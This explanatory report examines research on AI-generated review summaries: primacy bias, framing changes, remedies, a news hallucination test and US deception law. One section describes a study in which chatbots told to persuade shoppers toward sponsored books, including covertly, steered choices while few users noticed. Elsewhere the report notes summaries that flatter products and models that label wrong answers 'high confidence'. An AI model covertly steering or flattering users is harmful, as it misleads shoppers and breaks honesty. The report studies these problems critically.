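Evidence from after the sale could show whether summaries help customers or bias them. If summaries mislead people, more customers should return the product, give it a low rating or stop using the shop. No published experiment on review summaries appears to have followed the same customers from reading a summary to buying a product and then judging it, though some studies come close.

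The best data on product returns come from uses of AI other than review summaries. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven large experiments on an international shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with offering no live help. AI-written product descriptions and better interpretation of searches raised sales by about 2% to 3%. Returns did not increase and customer ratings did not fall. Two of the researchers were consultants to the company and a third worked there.

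This is reassuring, but an average return rate can hide a high return rate among the extra sales. If a shop's customers return 10% of purchases, and AI adds 2.5% to sales but half of the extra purchases come back, the overall return rate rises only to about 11%. Many people also keep disappointing products because returning them is a nuisance. Fang and colleagues say that their data can't separate the effect of better information from that of more persuasive text. None of the seven experiments involved summaries of reviews.

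The most relevant evidence on later satisfaction comes from TripAdvisor, which added AI summaries for some hotels in November 2023. In *The Effect of Review Summary*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues compared reviews of 619 hotels on TripAdvisor with reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, which had no such summaries, because an improvement in a hotel itself should affect ratings on both sites. After the summaries appeared, average ratings on TripAdvisor rose by 0.056 points relative to Expedia, on a five-point scale. If the summaries had led guests to book unsuitable hotels, ratings would probably have fallen.

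But there were also 18% fewer new reviews, and the share that were strongly negative dropped by 1.2 percentage points. If those were one-star reviews and the rest averaged 4.3 stars, losing them would raise the average by about 0.04 points, which is most of the increase. Perhaps fewer guests had bad stays, or perhaps just as many did, but some saw a summary that already covered the hotel and didn't bother to write.

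The researchers have supported both interpretations. *The Effect of Review Summary* concludes that summaries discouraged people from writing reviews and that inexperienced reviewers imitated the summaries, which were mostly very positive. *"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the higher ratings to a better match between guests and hotels, and reports no sign of imitation. It also reports that ratings became less varied and that hotels' performance improved. The change in ratings can't show which interpretation is right, because it depends on who chooses to write a review. A survey of all guests, including those who wrote nothing, would be more informative.

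Another test is whether summaries help poor products most. Quan and Shen found that TripAdvisor's summaries exaggerated most for low-rated hotels, so if the exaggeration attracts customers, those hotels should gain the most bookings. On Amazon, however, Wang and Wang found that sales increased more for products with higher ratings. This is only weak evidence against bias as the main explanation. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, and the average rating was 4.4 stars, so the sample contained few poorly rated products. Ratings can also be misleading, since sellers of bad products have the most reason to buy fake reviews.

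Holtz mentioned a slower harm when discussing the TripAdvisor study. Earlier research on online marketplaces found that people who have a bad experience with one seller tend to think less of the whole marketplace. Misleading summaries could therefore raise sales for a few weeks and reduce them later, as disappointed customers go elsewhere. Wayfair's three-week test was too short to detect such a later drop.

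Researchers could directly test whether AI summaries change real purchases by adapting the British fake-review experiment. They could use products whose quality has been independently tested and show people a faithful summary, a flattering one or none, alongside the usual reviews. Participants would spend real money and be free to buy nothing. The experiment could then measure separately how much faithful summaries help people choose good products and how much flattering ones bias them toward bad ones.

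## Why summaries drift from the review, and attempts to prevent it

The San Diego team's main explanation for altered summaries is primacy bias, in which a model gives too much weight to what comes first. Suppose a customer praises a headlamp's brightness for three paragraphs and reports in the fourth that the strap snapped. A model that relied mostly on the opening would describe a good headlamp. The team found that summaries resemble the start of a text slightly more than the rest. But nobody has shown that this changes a summary's tone, and the remedies the team tried did little to preserve the tone of the original review.

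Live Science also attributed the rise in purchases to models' unreliability on information outside their training data. That can't explain a distorted review summary, because the model has the whole review in its prompt. The article called the reliance on openings "lost in the middle", a phrase from research on question answering. Ma (2025) explains in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* that models in those experiments were most accurate when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of a long input. If summaries followed the same pattern, they would probably include a complaint from a review's last paragraph. The team's explanation therefore depends on models favoring only the beginning.

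### Measuring the pull of the opening

Alessa and colleagues split each source text into three equal parts and compared each part with the summary. For the comparison they used an embedding model, a program that converts a text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. If a and b are two such lists, their cosine similarity is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

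This treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction. A value of 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

The researchers counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. The primacy score is the share of such summaries,

ψ = (1/n) × Σ I(bᵢ > mᵢ + 0.05),

where bᵢ and mᵢ are the similarities of summary number i to the beginning and the middle, and I marks the cases that meet the condition. A summary with similarities of 0.88 and 0.82 counts, and one with 0.88 and 0.84 does not.

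The table gives the scores for both kinds of text, with the average similarities for reviews.

| Model | Primacy score, reviews | Primacy score, interviews | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.6% | 6.1% | 0.848 | 0.826 | 0.825 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.0% | 4.0% | 0.855 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.4% | 5.1% | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.840 |
| Phi-3-mini | 5.4% | 4.9% | 0.836 | 0.822 | 0.823 |
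| Gemma-3-27B | 23.7% | 17.6% | 0.924 | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.6% | 13.0% | 0.921 | 0.896 | 0.893 |

The 10.12% in the published abstract is the simple average of the twelve scores. The average for reviews alone is 11.8%. The preprint covered only the first four models and reported 5.94%, so adding Gemma and Qwen raised the average by more than two thirds. Alessa and colleagues told a reviewer that the new results showed "similar patterns", although Gemma and Qwen's scores on reviews were about three times as high as those of the first four models.

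### The threshold and the missing last third

Reviewer HufX objected that the 0.05 threshold had no justification and that the team hadn't checked how other values would affect the score. The researchers replied that it was "a simple heuristic" and listed it as a limitation. HufX also thought the similarities for the different thirds overlapped too much to show a real effect. In response, the team ran paired t-tests comparing the beginning and middle of each text, and found a difference far too consistent to be due to chance for all five models in the reply.

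The t-tests also make it possible to estimate what other thresholds would have given. In a paired test,

t = average gap / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the gaps. For Llama-3-8B on reviews, t is 28.3, n is 1,000 and the average gap is 0.018, so s is about 0.020. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 6% of them exceed 0.05, close to the reported 7.0%. The same calculation for Gemma gives 25%, close to the reported 23.7%. Since the bell curve fits reasonably well, it can supply rough figures for other thresholds:

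| Threshold | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 81% |
| 0.02 | 46% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 25% |
| 0.10 | under 0.1% | 1% |

Summaries do tend to favour the beginning of the source text, and the tendency is widespread, but the number that count as biased depends almost entirely on the threshold. The abstract's figure of 10.12% means little without evidence of how large a gap a reader would notice, and the team did not calibrate the threshold against readers' judgements.

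Reviewer T6h9 noticed that the score ignores the last third. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had left it out to keep primacy bias separate from recency bias, the opposite tendency to favour what comes last, and that they had reported the similarities for the last third as well. On reviews these are almost the same as for the middle, so including them would probably not have changed the scores much. "Lost in the middle" would predict a rise at the end, but the similarities show no sign of one. Still, if a customer starts with praise and finishes with a complaint, the complaint falls in the part that the score ignores. The area chair found the distinction between the two biases "a little sloppy" and suggested either measuring recency too or concentrating on primacy.

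A more basic problem is that even a good summary may resemble the review's opening. Customers often begin by saying what they bought, what they use it for and whether they like it, and any summary has to include much of this. Later paragraphs may go into detail that a short text can't hold. Embeddings also depend heavily on subject matter. "The battery is excellent" and "the battery is terrible" may get fairly similar lists of numbers, so a summary could resemble the opening in its topics but still report the verdict from the end.

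### Whether primacy bias changes the tone

A researcher has to reorder the same material to separate the effect of its position from the effect of its content. Ma did this with 120 American news articles about abortion, grouped into 40 sets of three. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral, all of similar length. Ma gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to write a neutral overview that fairly represented every side.

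The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. On a measure that compares the embeddings of individual words in context, articles supporting abortion rights scored 0.038 higher in first place than in second, and opposing articles scored 0.024 higher. Scores for second and third place did not differ reliably. Because each article appeared in every position, its content can't explain the result. Position had a modest effect, accounting for about 7% of the variation in scores for supporting and neutral articles and 4% for opposing ones. Measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no reliable effect.

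This is good evidence that one fairly recent model has primacy bias. It matters most for summaries of many reviews, where the review at the top of the list might get extra weight. But Ma measured similarity, not tone, and moved whole articles rather than the paragraphs of one review.

The San Diego researchers tested each summary for both primacy bias and framing changes, so they could have compared framing changes in summaries with and without primacy bias. The preprint gives only the two separate rates, but these limit how many of the framing changes primacy bias, as the team defined it, could explain. Phi-3-mini changed the framing of 34.5% of reviews, but only 5.4% of its summaries had primacy bias. Even if all of those summaries also changed the framing, they would account for 16% of the changes. The limit is about half for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models, 71% for Qwen and 89%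 for Gemma. Primacy bias could therefore be a major cause for Qwen and Gemma, though nothing shows that it is. A lower threshold for primacy bias would raise all these limits.

The direction of the changes doesn't fit the primacy bias explanation very well either. Primacy bias should make a summary too positive only if the review starts more positively than it continues, and too negative if the complaints come first. The Samsung tablet review begins with praise and ends with the return, so its summary should have been too positive, but it was more negative than the review.

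The team came closest to a causal test when they shuffled the sentences of each review before Llama-3-8B summarised it. Framing changes rose from 14.5% to 21.2%. This shows that sentence order affects a summary's tone, but not that the original order was distorting it, because shuffling also makes a review harder to understand. For example, "I loved it for a week. Then the battery died" describes a disappointment, but with the sentences reversed it could almost describe a recovery.

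### Four kinds of remedy

Alessa and colleagues tried 15 ways to keep summaries from drifting from the source text, testing them on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini. Five of these changed the prompt. The simplest prompt began "You are an unbiased summarizer" and told the model to preserve the original sentiment and not to omit the middle. Others had the model describe the beginning, middle and end separately before summarising, or criticise its own draft and rewrite it. Prompts cost almost nothing and can be used with any chatbot, but they depend on the model being able to follow them.

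A second approach is to summarise the review in parts. In the version called Weighted Summaries, the model summarises each third separately, using 33%, 34% and 33% of the permitted length, and the program joins the results. This prevents the opening from taking up space needed for the end. However, if a customer spends two thirds of a review on the box and the delivery, most of the summary will be about them too.

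Reordering keeps all of the text but changes its sequence. The team tried shuffling sentences, and also tried estimating how much attention the model gave each paragraph and rearranging the paragraphs accordingly. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) lists reordering among the lighter remedies that researchers have proposed for position effects. Reordering suits collections better than single reviews, because separate reviews have no natural order to disrupt.

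The remaining six remedies intervene while the model is writing. The method called Weighted Token Decoding multiplies the probability of each possible next token by a weight and rescales the results to add up to 1:

new pᵢ = wᵢ × pᵢ / Σ (wⱼ × pⱼ).

The team gave negative words a weight of 0.3 and important words from the middle of the review a weight of 2. Suppose a model has written "the battery is" and gives "disappointing" a probability of 50%, "adequate" 30% and "good" 20%. With a weight of 0.3 on "disappointing" and 1 on the others, the probabilities become 23%, 46% and 31%. A model that always picks the most likely word would now write "adequate", even if the customer found the battery disappointing.

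The results for Llama-3-8B on reviews were as follows:

| Kind of remedy | Method | Framing changes | Primacy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Prompt | Instruction to be unbiased | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Prompt | Step-by-step analysis | 15.3% | 22.6% |
| Prompt | Fill in beginning, middle and end | 15.2% | 21.9% |
| Prompt | Imagine biased versions, then rewrite | 14.7% | 22.5% |
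| Prompt | Criticise own draft, then rewrite | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Dividing | Summarise parts, then merge | 16.5% | 15.4% |
| Dividing | Weighted Summaries | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Reordering | Sort paragraphs by attention | 16.9% | 17.5% |
| Reordering | Shuffle sentences | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| Word choice | Boost words from neglected parts | 15.6% | 19.5% |
| Word choice | Weighted Token Decoding | 13.6% | 18.4% |
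| Word choice | Adjust randomness (Mirostat) | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Word choice | Reject words that unbalance coverage | 14.3% | 18.9% |
| Word choice | Compare with a deliberately biased prompt | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| Word choice | Explain word choices, reject bad ones | 16.1% | 18.9% |

Weighted Token Decoding had the lowest framing-change rate, but it prevented a net of only nine changes in 1,000 reviews. That is well within the margin of error, and the best of 15 attempts will usually look slightly better than the baseline by chance. Meanwhile, the primacy score rose from 7.0% to 18.4%.

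### Why the remedies seemed to make primacy bias worse

All 15 methods raised Llama-3-8B's primacy score, including those designed to lower it. Across the three models and both kinds of text, the score fell in only one of 90 combinations, from 5.4% to 4.2% for Phi-3-mini with Mirostat. It's hard to believe that giving each third of a review an equal share of the summary really doubles the model's reliance on the opening.

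Another explanation may be that the remedies made Llama-3-8B's summaries longer or more detailed than the baseline ones. With almost every remedy, its summaries became more similar to all three parts of the review. For Weighted Summaries, the average similarity over the thirds rose from 0.843 to 0.910. Longer or more detailed summaries could also have widened the gaps between thirds. If so, a fixed threshold of 0.05 would flag more summaries even if the balance between the parts had not become worse. Gemma and Qwen, which had high primacy scores, had similarities in the same upper range without any remedy.

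The results from the five prompts support this suspicion. The prompts contain quite different instructions, but on Llama-3-8B the similarity to the first third was 0.909 for all five. Something they had in common probably mattered more than these differences.

The most discouraging result for prompts came from Llama-3.2-3B. When the team told it to be unbiased and preserve the sentiment, the framing-change rate for reviews rose from 14.9% to 24.0%. The request for neutrality is unlikely to be the cause, because the other four prompts raised the rate to between 23.0% and 23.8%. On Phi-3-mini, the same five prompts lowered the rate from 34.5% to between 22.8% and 25.5%.

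Careful instructions can backfire in other kinds of summary, though. Healthcare in Europe describes a study in which Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee had ten leading models summarise scientific papers. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the papers did, and asking for accuracy made the problem worse.

Phi-3-mini had the most room for improvement. It did best with the method that has the model explain its word choices every few tokens and rejects a word if the explanation mentions reversing the sentiment or ignoring the middle of the text. Its framing-change rate fell to 22.5%, a drop much too large to be due to chance. But on Llama-3.2-3B, all 15 methods raised the rate for reviews. The UC San Diego researchers reported that no method worked in every case.

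### A remedy that could increase the bias towards buying

A more serious problem with Weighted Token Decoding than its small benefit is that it makes negative words less likely in every summary, including summaries of bad products. The team tried this because the most common change was from a positive review to a neutral summary, and removing some negative words might keep those summaries positive. But if a customer hated the product, a faithful summary most needs the negative words. Suppressing them could make the summary of a negative review neutral or that of a neutral review positive, and upward shifts made people in the purchasing experiment choose the product more often.

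A remedy could lower the framing-change rate while making more summaries flattering, because the rate counts changes in both directions together. Without a remedy, Llama-3-8B made 65 reviews in 1,000 sound better and 80 sound worse. Suppose, hypothetically, that suppressing negative words prevented 40 of the downward shifts but created 31 new upward ones. The total would fall from 145 to 136, exactly the reported improvement, while the number of flattering summaries would rise from 65 to 96. Alessa and colleagues reported the direction of changes for the original summaries but only the total for each remedy, so it is unknown whether this happened.

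Reporting upward and downward shifts separately would fix the problem, as would reporting separate rates for reviews that started out positive, neutral and negative. A developer could also make the weights depend on the source review, leaving negative words alone when the review is negative.

The method wasn't reliable even by the team's own measure, the framing-change rate. It lowered the rate for reviews on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, but raised it for reviews on Llama-3.2-3B and for interviews on all three models.

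### Checking a summary opinion by opinion

*OpinioRAG* (2025), which generates short highlights from large numbers of reviews, checks each feature of a product separately instead of giving the whole text a single label. If most opinions about a hotel's breakfast are negative, the highlight about breakfast should be negative too. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) uses a similar test with five levels, from very negative to very positive. The extra levels can catch a summary that turns "terrible" into "disappointing", which the San Diego labels would miss. However, both tests compare a summary with the most common opinion, so neither guarantees that a minority's complaint will appear.

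*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) examines which of the reviewers' opinions a summary covers. Software extracts the distinct positive and negative opinions from a product's reviews, and people judge whether each one appears in the summary. For the tablet review, this would give more detail than recording that the sentiment changed from neutral to negative. By a rough count, the customer gives seven reasons to like the tablet and six to dislike it. The summary includes two of the reasons to like it and four of the reasons to dislike it, so it leans towards the complaints, and the missing points are easy to identify. However, counting distinct opinions gives a complaint from 1% of customers the same weight as one from half of them.

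Some newer systems also decide on the verdict before the language model starts to write. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tested this on critics' reviews of films. Around 40% of the films had critics who directly disagreed about at least one aspect, such as the plot or the pacing. The researchers used a model to record each critic's opinion of seven aspects. A separate calculation then looked for the overall description ω that differed least from the critics' views K₁ to Kₙ, by minimising

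D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ)).

In this formula, d measures the disagreement with one critic, and f combines the disagreements into a single number. Finally, a language model turned the chosen description into a paragraph but did not determine the verdict.

Deciding the verdict in a separate calculation first helped the two Llama models a great deal, but made little difference to models that could already combine reviews well, whatever their size. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10. On preserving positive, negative and mixed opinions, the calculation raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 1.45 to 6.88 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 3.81 to 7.23. Qwen3-4B, which is also small, scored 7.12 without the calculation and 7.06 with it. GPT-5 improved only from 7.06 to 7.60, and its score for showing where critics disagreed fell from 6.66 to 5.13.

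Aghaebe and colleagues present the calculation as an alternative to majority voting, but whether it differs depends on the choice of f. If f adds up the disagreements and the aspects are independent, the description with the lowest total gives the majority opinion on each aspect, except in ties. Seven critics who liked the pacing would outvote three who didn't. The calculation's advantage is that a person can inspect the verdict and the rule behind it before a model writes anything.

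Classifying opinions first doesn't protect against bad input. Amazon's system does this too, and Zhai and Ching still found signs that fake reviews influence its summaries. Aghaebe and colleagues also didn't test how their summaries affect readers. The San Diego team could test this for single reviews by repeating the purchasing experiment with a third version of each text, a summary corrected to match the customer's verdict on every feature.

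## The 60% hallucination figure

The 60% hallucination figure comes from a separate test on political news, which involved no products, reviews or shoppers. Live Science also put the figure in its headline, as an "alarming 60% hallucination rate", and wrongly said that the models hallucinated this often when asked about the products or the reviews.

UC San Diego's announcement makes the mistake easy to understand. It gave the 60% figure straight after the figure for altered reviews, described the models as "answering user questions", and mentioned news only in the next sentence. The researchers, not users, submitted the news items. MediaPost correctly placed the figure in "a separate news-verification task", but added that some answers were fabricated, although the models could reply only True or False.

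The 60% hallucination figure does not affect the purchasing result, because participants in the purchasing experiment read review summaries and saw none of the models' answers from the news test.

Review summaries can also contain hallucinations. For example, a summary of a radio review might list a waterproof case that the customer never mentioned. At Wayfair, evaluators found some kind of error in about one summary in six. This figure is more relevant to shoppers than the 60%, though it describes a different system.

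### The news test

For the test, Alessa and colleagues collected political articles published after April 2025 by nine news organisations, including the BBC, Reuters and the New York Times. They used a language model to write a negated version of each article's description, then checked the negated versions by hand. As an invented example, "The Senate passed the budget" would become "The Senate did not pass the budget". This gave 2,801 pairs, each with one real description and one false one.

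The preprint has results for Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini, which had no access to the web. The team says the models' training data ended in October 2024 at the latest, so all the articles were too recent to be included. The prompt told each model to "predict if the event has occured or not" and to answer only True or False.

The main measure was strict accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gets both items right:

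s = (1/n) × Σ I(real item i marked True and false item i marked False),

where n is the number of pairs and I equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The measure prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer. A program that always answered True would be right about every real item, but its strict accuracy would be zero. Tossing a coin for each item would give 25%.

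The first three columns of figures below are the results that Alessa and colleagues reported in the preprint. The rest follow by subtraction.

| Model | Real items right | False items right | Both right (strict accuracy) | True to both | False to both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 42% | 21% | 54% | 21% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 72% | 15% | 20% | 57% | 8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 9% | 98% | 8% | 1% | 90% | 1% |

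All three models scored below a coin flip, mainly because they gave the same answer to both items in at least three quarters of the pairs. Llama-3-8B accepted both a statement and its negation more than half the time. This is a serious fault in a fact-checker, because it takes no knowledge of the news to see that both can't be true. But when Llama-3-8B gave different answers, it got both right about 84% of the time. It may have judged which version sounded more plausible.

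### Where 60.33% comes from

In the published abstract, Alessa and colleagues report that models "hallucinate on 60.33% of post-knowledge-cutoff questions", averaged across all tested models. The number matches the average share of real items that the three models marked as false:

(25 + 65 + 91) / 3 = 60.33.

The average probably covers only these three models, although the study tested six. The figure was already in the abstract the team submitted in July 2025, before they added Gemma and Qwen in September. The averages for framing changes and primacy bias rose after that, but this one stayed the same to the second decimal place. The preprint's abstract had given 57.33%, which the same calculation does not reproduce.

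If this is how the researchers calculated the figure, it leaves out half of the test, because it ignores the answers to false items. Other ways of counting give very different error rates:

| What counts as an error | Mean of the three models | Always answering True | Always answering False | Tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real item marked False | 60.3% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| A false item marked True | 29.3% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
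| Any wrong answer | 44.8% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A pair with at least one wrong answer | 85.3% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

By the measure in the first row, a program that labeled every false story as true would have a hallucination rate of zero. UC San Diego said the hallucinations occurred on news items "either real or fake", but the error rate for both kinds together is about 45%. The announcement also follows the 60% figure with a quotation about low accuracy, but Live Science's longer version shows that the researchers were writing about strict accuracy, on which the models failed 85% of the time.

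The average also depends heavily on Phi-3-mini, which answered False to 91% of the real items and 98% of the false ones. Without that model, the average would be 45% instead of 60%.

### Whether a forced guess is a hallucination

Researchers commonly use "hallucination" for output that seems plausible but departs from the user's input, the earlier text or factual knowledge, according to *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a benchmark for automatic fact-checkers. An answer of "False" about a real event fits this definition because it contradicts the facts. It could also do harm, because a user who is wrongly told that a law hasn't passed is misinformed, whatever the reason for the answer. The San Diego team was concerned that such answers could reinforce a mistaken belief or persuade people who regard the chatbot as an authority.

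The prompt did not allow the most accurate answer, which was that the model could not know. Someone back from a year at sea who had to mark a hundred headlines true or false would get many wrong without making anything up. *Hallucination* usually suggests that a model has made up a false claim, but these models had to choose one of two words. Phi-3-mini's answers in particular look more like a tendency to answer no than a set of false beliefs about politics.

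One of the team's remedies shows how ambiguous the answer False can be. The team told the model to answer True only if it was completely certain, and False if it had any doubt or lacked reliable information. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would answer False to every item from after its knowledge cutoff, and the team would score it wrong on every real one. Llama-3-8B did answer False more often with this prompt. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 36% on real items and rose from 42% to 84% on false ones, while its strict accuracy barely changed, from 21% to 22%.

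Reviewer HufX had a different reason to doubt that the results reflected real hallucinations. Some political events are predictable, such as a president remaining in office during a fixed term, so a model can be right about them without having read the news. The researchers accepted this limitation but replied that comparing the answers to true and negated items "provides a consistent measure of hallucination". The comparison shows how well a model distinguishes an event from its negation, but it can't separate a guess from a confident falsehood. A test that also allowed "I don't know" would do this better, because a model that answered wrongly would have done so despite having the option to decline.

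### How little the knowledge cutoff mattered

The team ran the same test on 2,700 articles from 2016 to 2020, well before any of the models' cutoffs. If missing training data caused most of the errors, the models should have done much better on these. They did only slightly better:

| Model | Strict accuracy, old news | Strict accuracy, recent news | Real items wrong, old news | Real items wrong, recent news |
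|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26% | 21% | 26% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19% | 15% | 52% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | 12% | 8% | 86% | 91% |
| Mean | 19.0% | 14.7% | 54.7% | 60.3% |

With this many pairs, a fall of four or five points in strict accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. But the models were already failing on about four in five pairs for news from before their cutoffs. By the measure the 60% seems to be based on, they were wrong about 55% of those earlier items, so the cutoff accounts for less than six points of the published figure. Llama-3-8B was slightly more accurate on real items from after its cutoff than on those from before it.

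Some of this small difference may not be due to the cutoff. The old articles were a random sample from 27 American publications, while the recent ones were all about politics and came from a different set of outlets. Political news might be harder to judge. A small model trained on a period's news also can't necessarily recall a particular article from it, which makes the poor results on old news less surprising.

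### Asking for a confidence label

Three of the team's 18 remedies were for the news test, and all three changed only the prompt. Besides the instruction to answer False when in doubt, the researchers tried telling each model its cutoff date and asking for "a good prediction" about later events. This made the models reject more items of both kinds, and strict accuracy on recent news fell to 18% for Llama-3-8B, 10% for Llama-3.2-3B and 2% for Phi-3-mini.

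The best remedy, which the researchers called Epistemic Tagging, asked the model to label each answer as high or low confidence. It had these effects on recent news:

| Model | Real items right | False items right | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75% → 78% | 42% → 37% | 21% → 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% → 53% | 72% → 64% | 15% → 23% |
| Phi-3-mini | 9% → 53% | 98% → 70% | 8% → 29% |

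Alessa and colleagues wrote that this method performed best across all models, but it slightly lowered Llama-3-8B's strict accuracy. Phi-3-mini's improvement, however, did not come merely from answering True more often. At first the model accepted 9% of real items and 2% of false ones, a gap of 7 points. With the labels it accepted 53% and 30%, a gap of 23 points. Even so, the three models' average strict accuracy was 23.7%, just below what random guessing would achieve.

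The confidence labels were of little use. Phi-3-mini labelled 98% of its answers about real recent items as high confidence, although only 53% of those answers were right. It also used the high label more often for recent news than for old news, when it should have done the opposite. Llama-3-8B used the high label at least 98% of the time in every condition. Only Llama-3.2-3B regularly used the low label, giving it to a third of its answers about real recent items.

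The method therefore seems to have helped for some reason other than the models identifying their uncertain answers. The prompt also told them to analyse each statement, which may have made them less likely to reject everything automatically. Showing users these confidence labels could make matters worse, because a wrong answer is more persuasive when marked "high confidence". Newer systems may have a similar problem. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported in May that AI tools might be hallucinating less but still gave inaccurate answers in "hyper-confident language".

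### Chatbots that search the web

The San Diego study tested models that had to rely on memory. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) points out that existing sources of knowledge can't show whether a claim about a new event is true. A chatbot that searches the web can look for a report published after the event, so the same question tests how well it finds and reads the news.

*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) is such a test. A language model wrote questions about events from after the tested models' cutoffs, using several articles for each, and a person accepted or rejected each question until 200 had passed. In the standard version, a model could run up to five searches and open up to five pages before giving a short factual answer, which is much harder to guess than True or False. Accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the model, the software around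 it and how much searching it could do. So web access can help a lot, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

A smaller test from August 2026 is closer to what ordinary users see. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had actually shelled two months earlier (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Every chatbot caught the falsehood. The chatbots also debunked most of the other false claims and did better than the search engines (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

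## When a slanted summary counts as deception

The models in the news test gave false answers, but a review summary can mislead without a single false sentence, for example if it praises a hotel's location and breakfast but omits the noise that a third of the guests complained about. In the United States, such a summary can count as deception even if nobody meant to mislead, and British rules on misleading reviews now explicitly cover summaries. As of early December 2026, no regulator in either country appears to have publicly brought a case over a slanted AI review summary.

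A slant can be accidental or deliberate. The San Diego team asked only for summaries, so when a model turned a complaint into praise, nobody had requested it. Some companies choose to show only the good points. Choi and colleagues list the retailers CarMax and Newegg as examples of positive-only summaries. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads AI-Generated From The Store Rating Reviews*, reports that Google has been adding a "What customers love" section to search ads, labeled as AI-generated from store reviews.

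Whether a slanted summary is deceptive doesn't depend only on whether the slant is deliberate. Readers expect praise under the heading "What customers love", so deliberately leaving out complaints there could mislead them less than accidentally leaving them out under "Customers say".

### Persuasion on request

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well a chatbot can steer shoppers when a company asks it to. The Princeton researchers recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

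Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and the detection score in the table is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | People | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
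| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference to how often people picked one, but telling the chatbot to persuade them raised the rate by 34 percentage points. That increase is close to the purchasing gap in the San Diego study, although Salvi and colleagues counted every conversation instead of selecting slanted ones. Without labels, only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias.

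The models rarely made outright false claims. They praised sponsored books lavishly, and added caveats to the others or described them in a few flat words. The caveats and flat descriptions were most strongly associated with success, but Salvi and colleagues did not vary the tactics separately, so they can't be sure which worked. The finding is relevant to summaries because it suggests a model can steer people by playing down the alternatives as well as by exaggerating.

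The stakes were low. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take one dollar instead, and more than 60% in every group took the dollar, so many of them probably had not cared much which book they chose. Salvi and colleagues interpret the persuasion as having created real conviction, because the share who kept the book did not differ significantly between groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups. Everyone had to choose a book, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect choices, not that it can make people buy more.

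### The American test of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) explained that a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. There is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
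3. The statement, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's decision about a product.

None of the conditions requires intent. The FTC doesn't have to find anyone who was misled either, because a practice only has to be likely to mislead.

Intent can still help prove a case. If a seller meant to convey a particular message, the FTC presumes that consumers who understood it that way were reasonable. If a seller knew that a claim was false, the FTC presumes that the claim was material. If a company's model slanted a summary by accident, that isn't a complete defence, but the FTC would have more to prove.

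Deliberate persuasion can be legal. The FTC generally ignores exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and a truthful advertisement may stress a product's strengths. A chatbot that promotes sponsored books while seeming impartial is harder to defend, because shoppers don't know about the sponsorship, which would affect how much they trust its recommendations.

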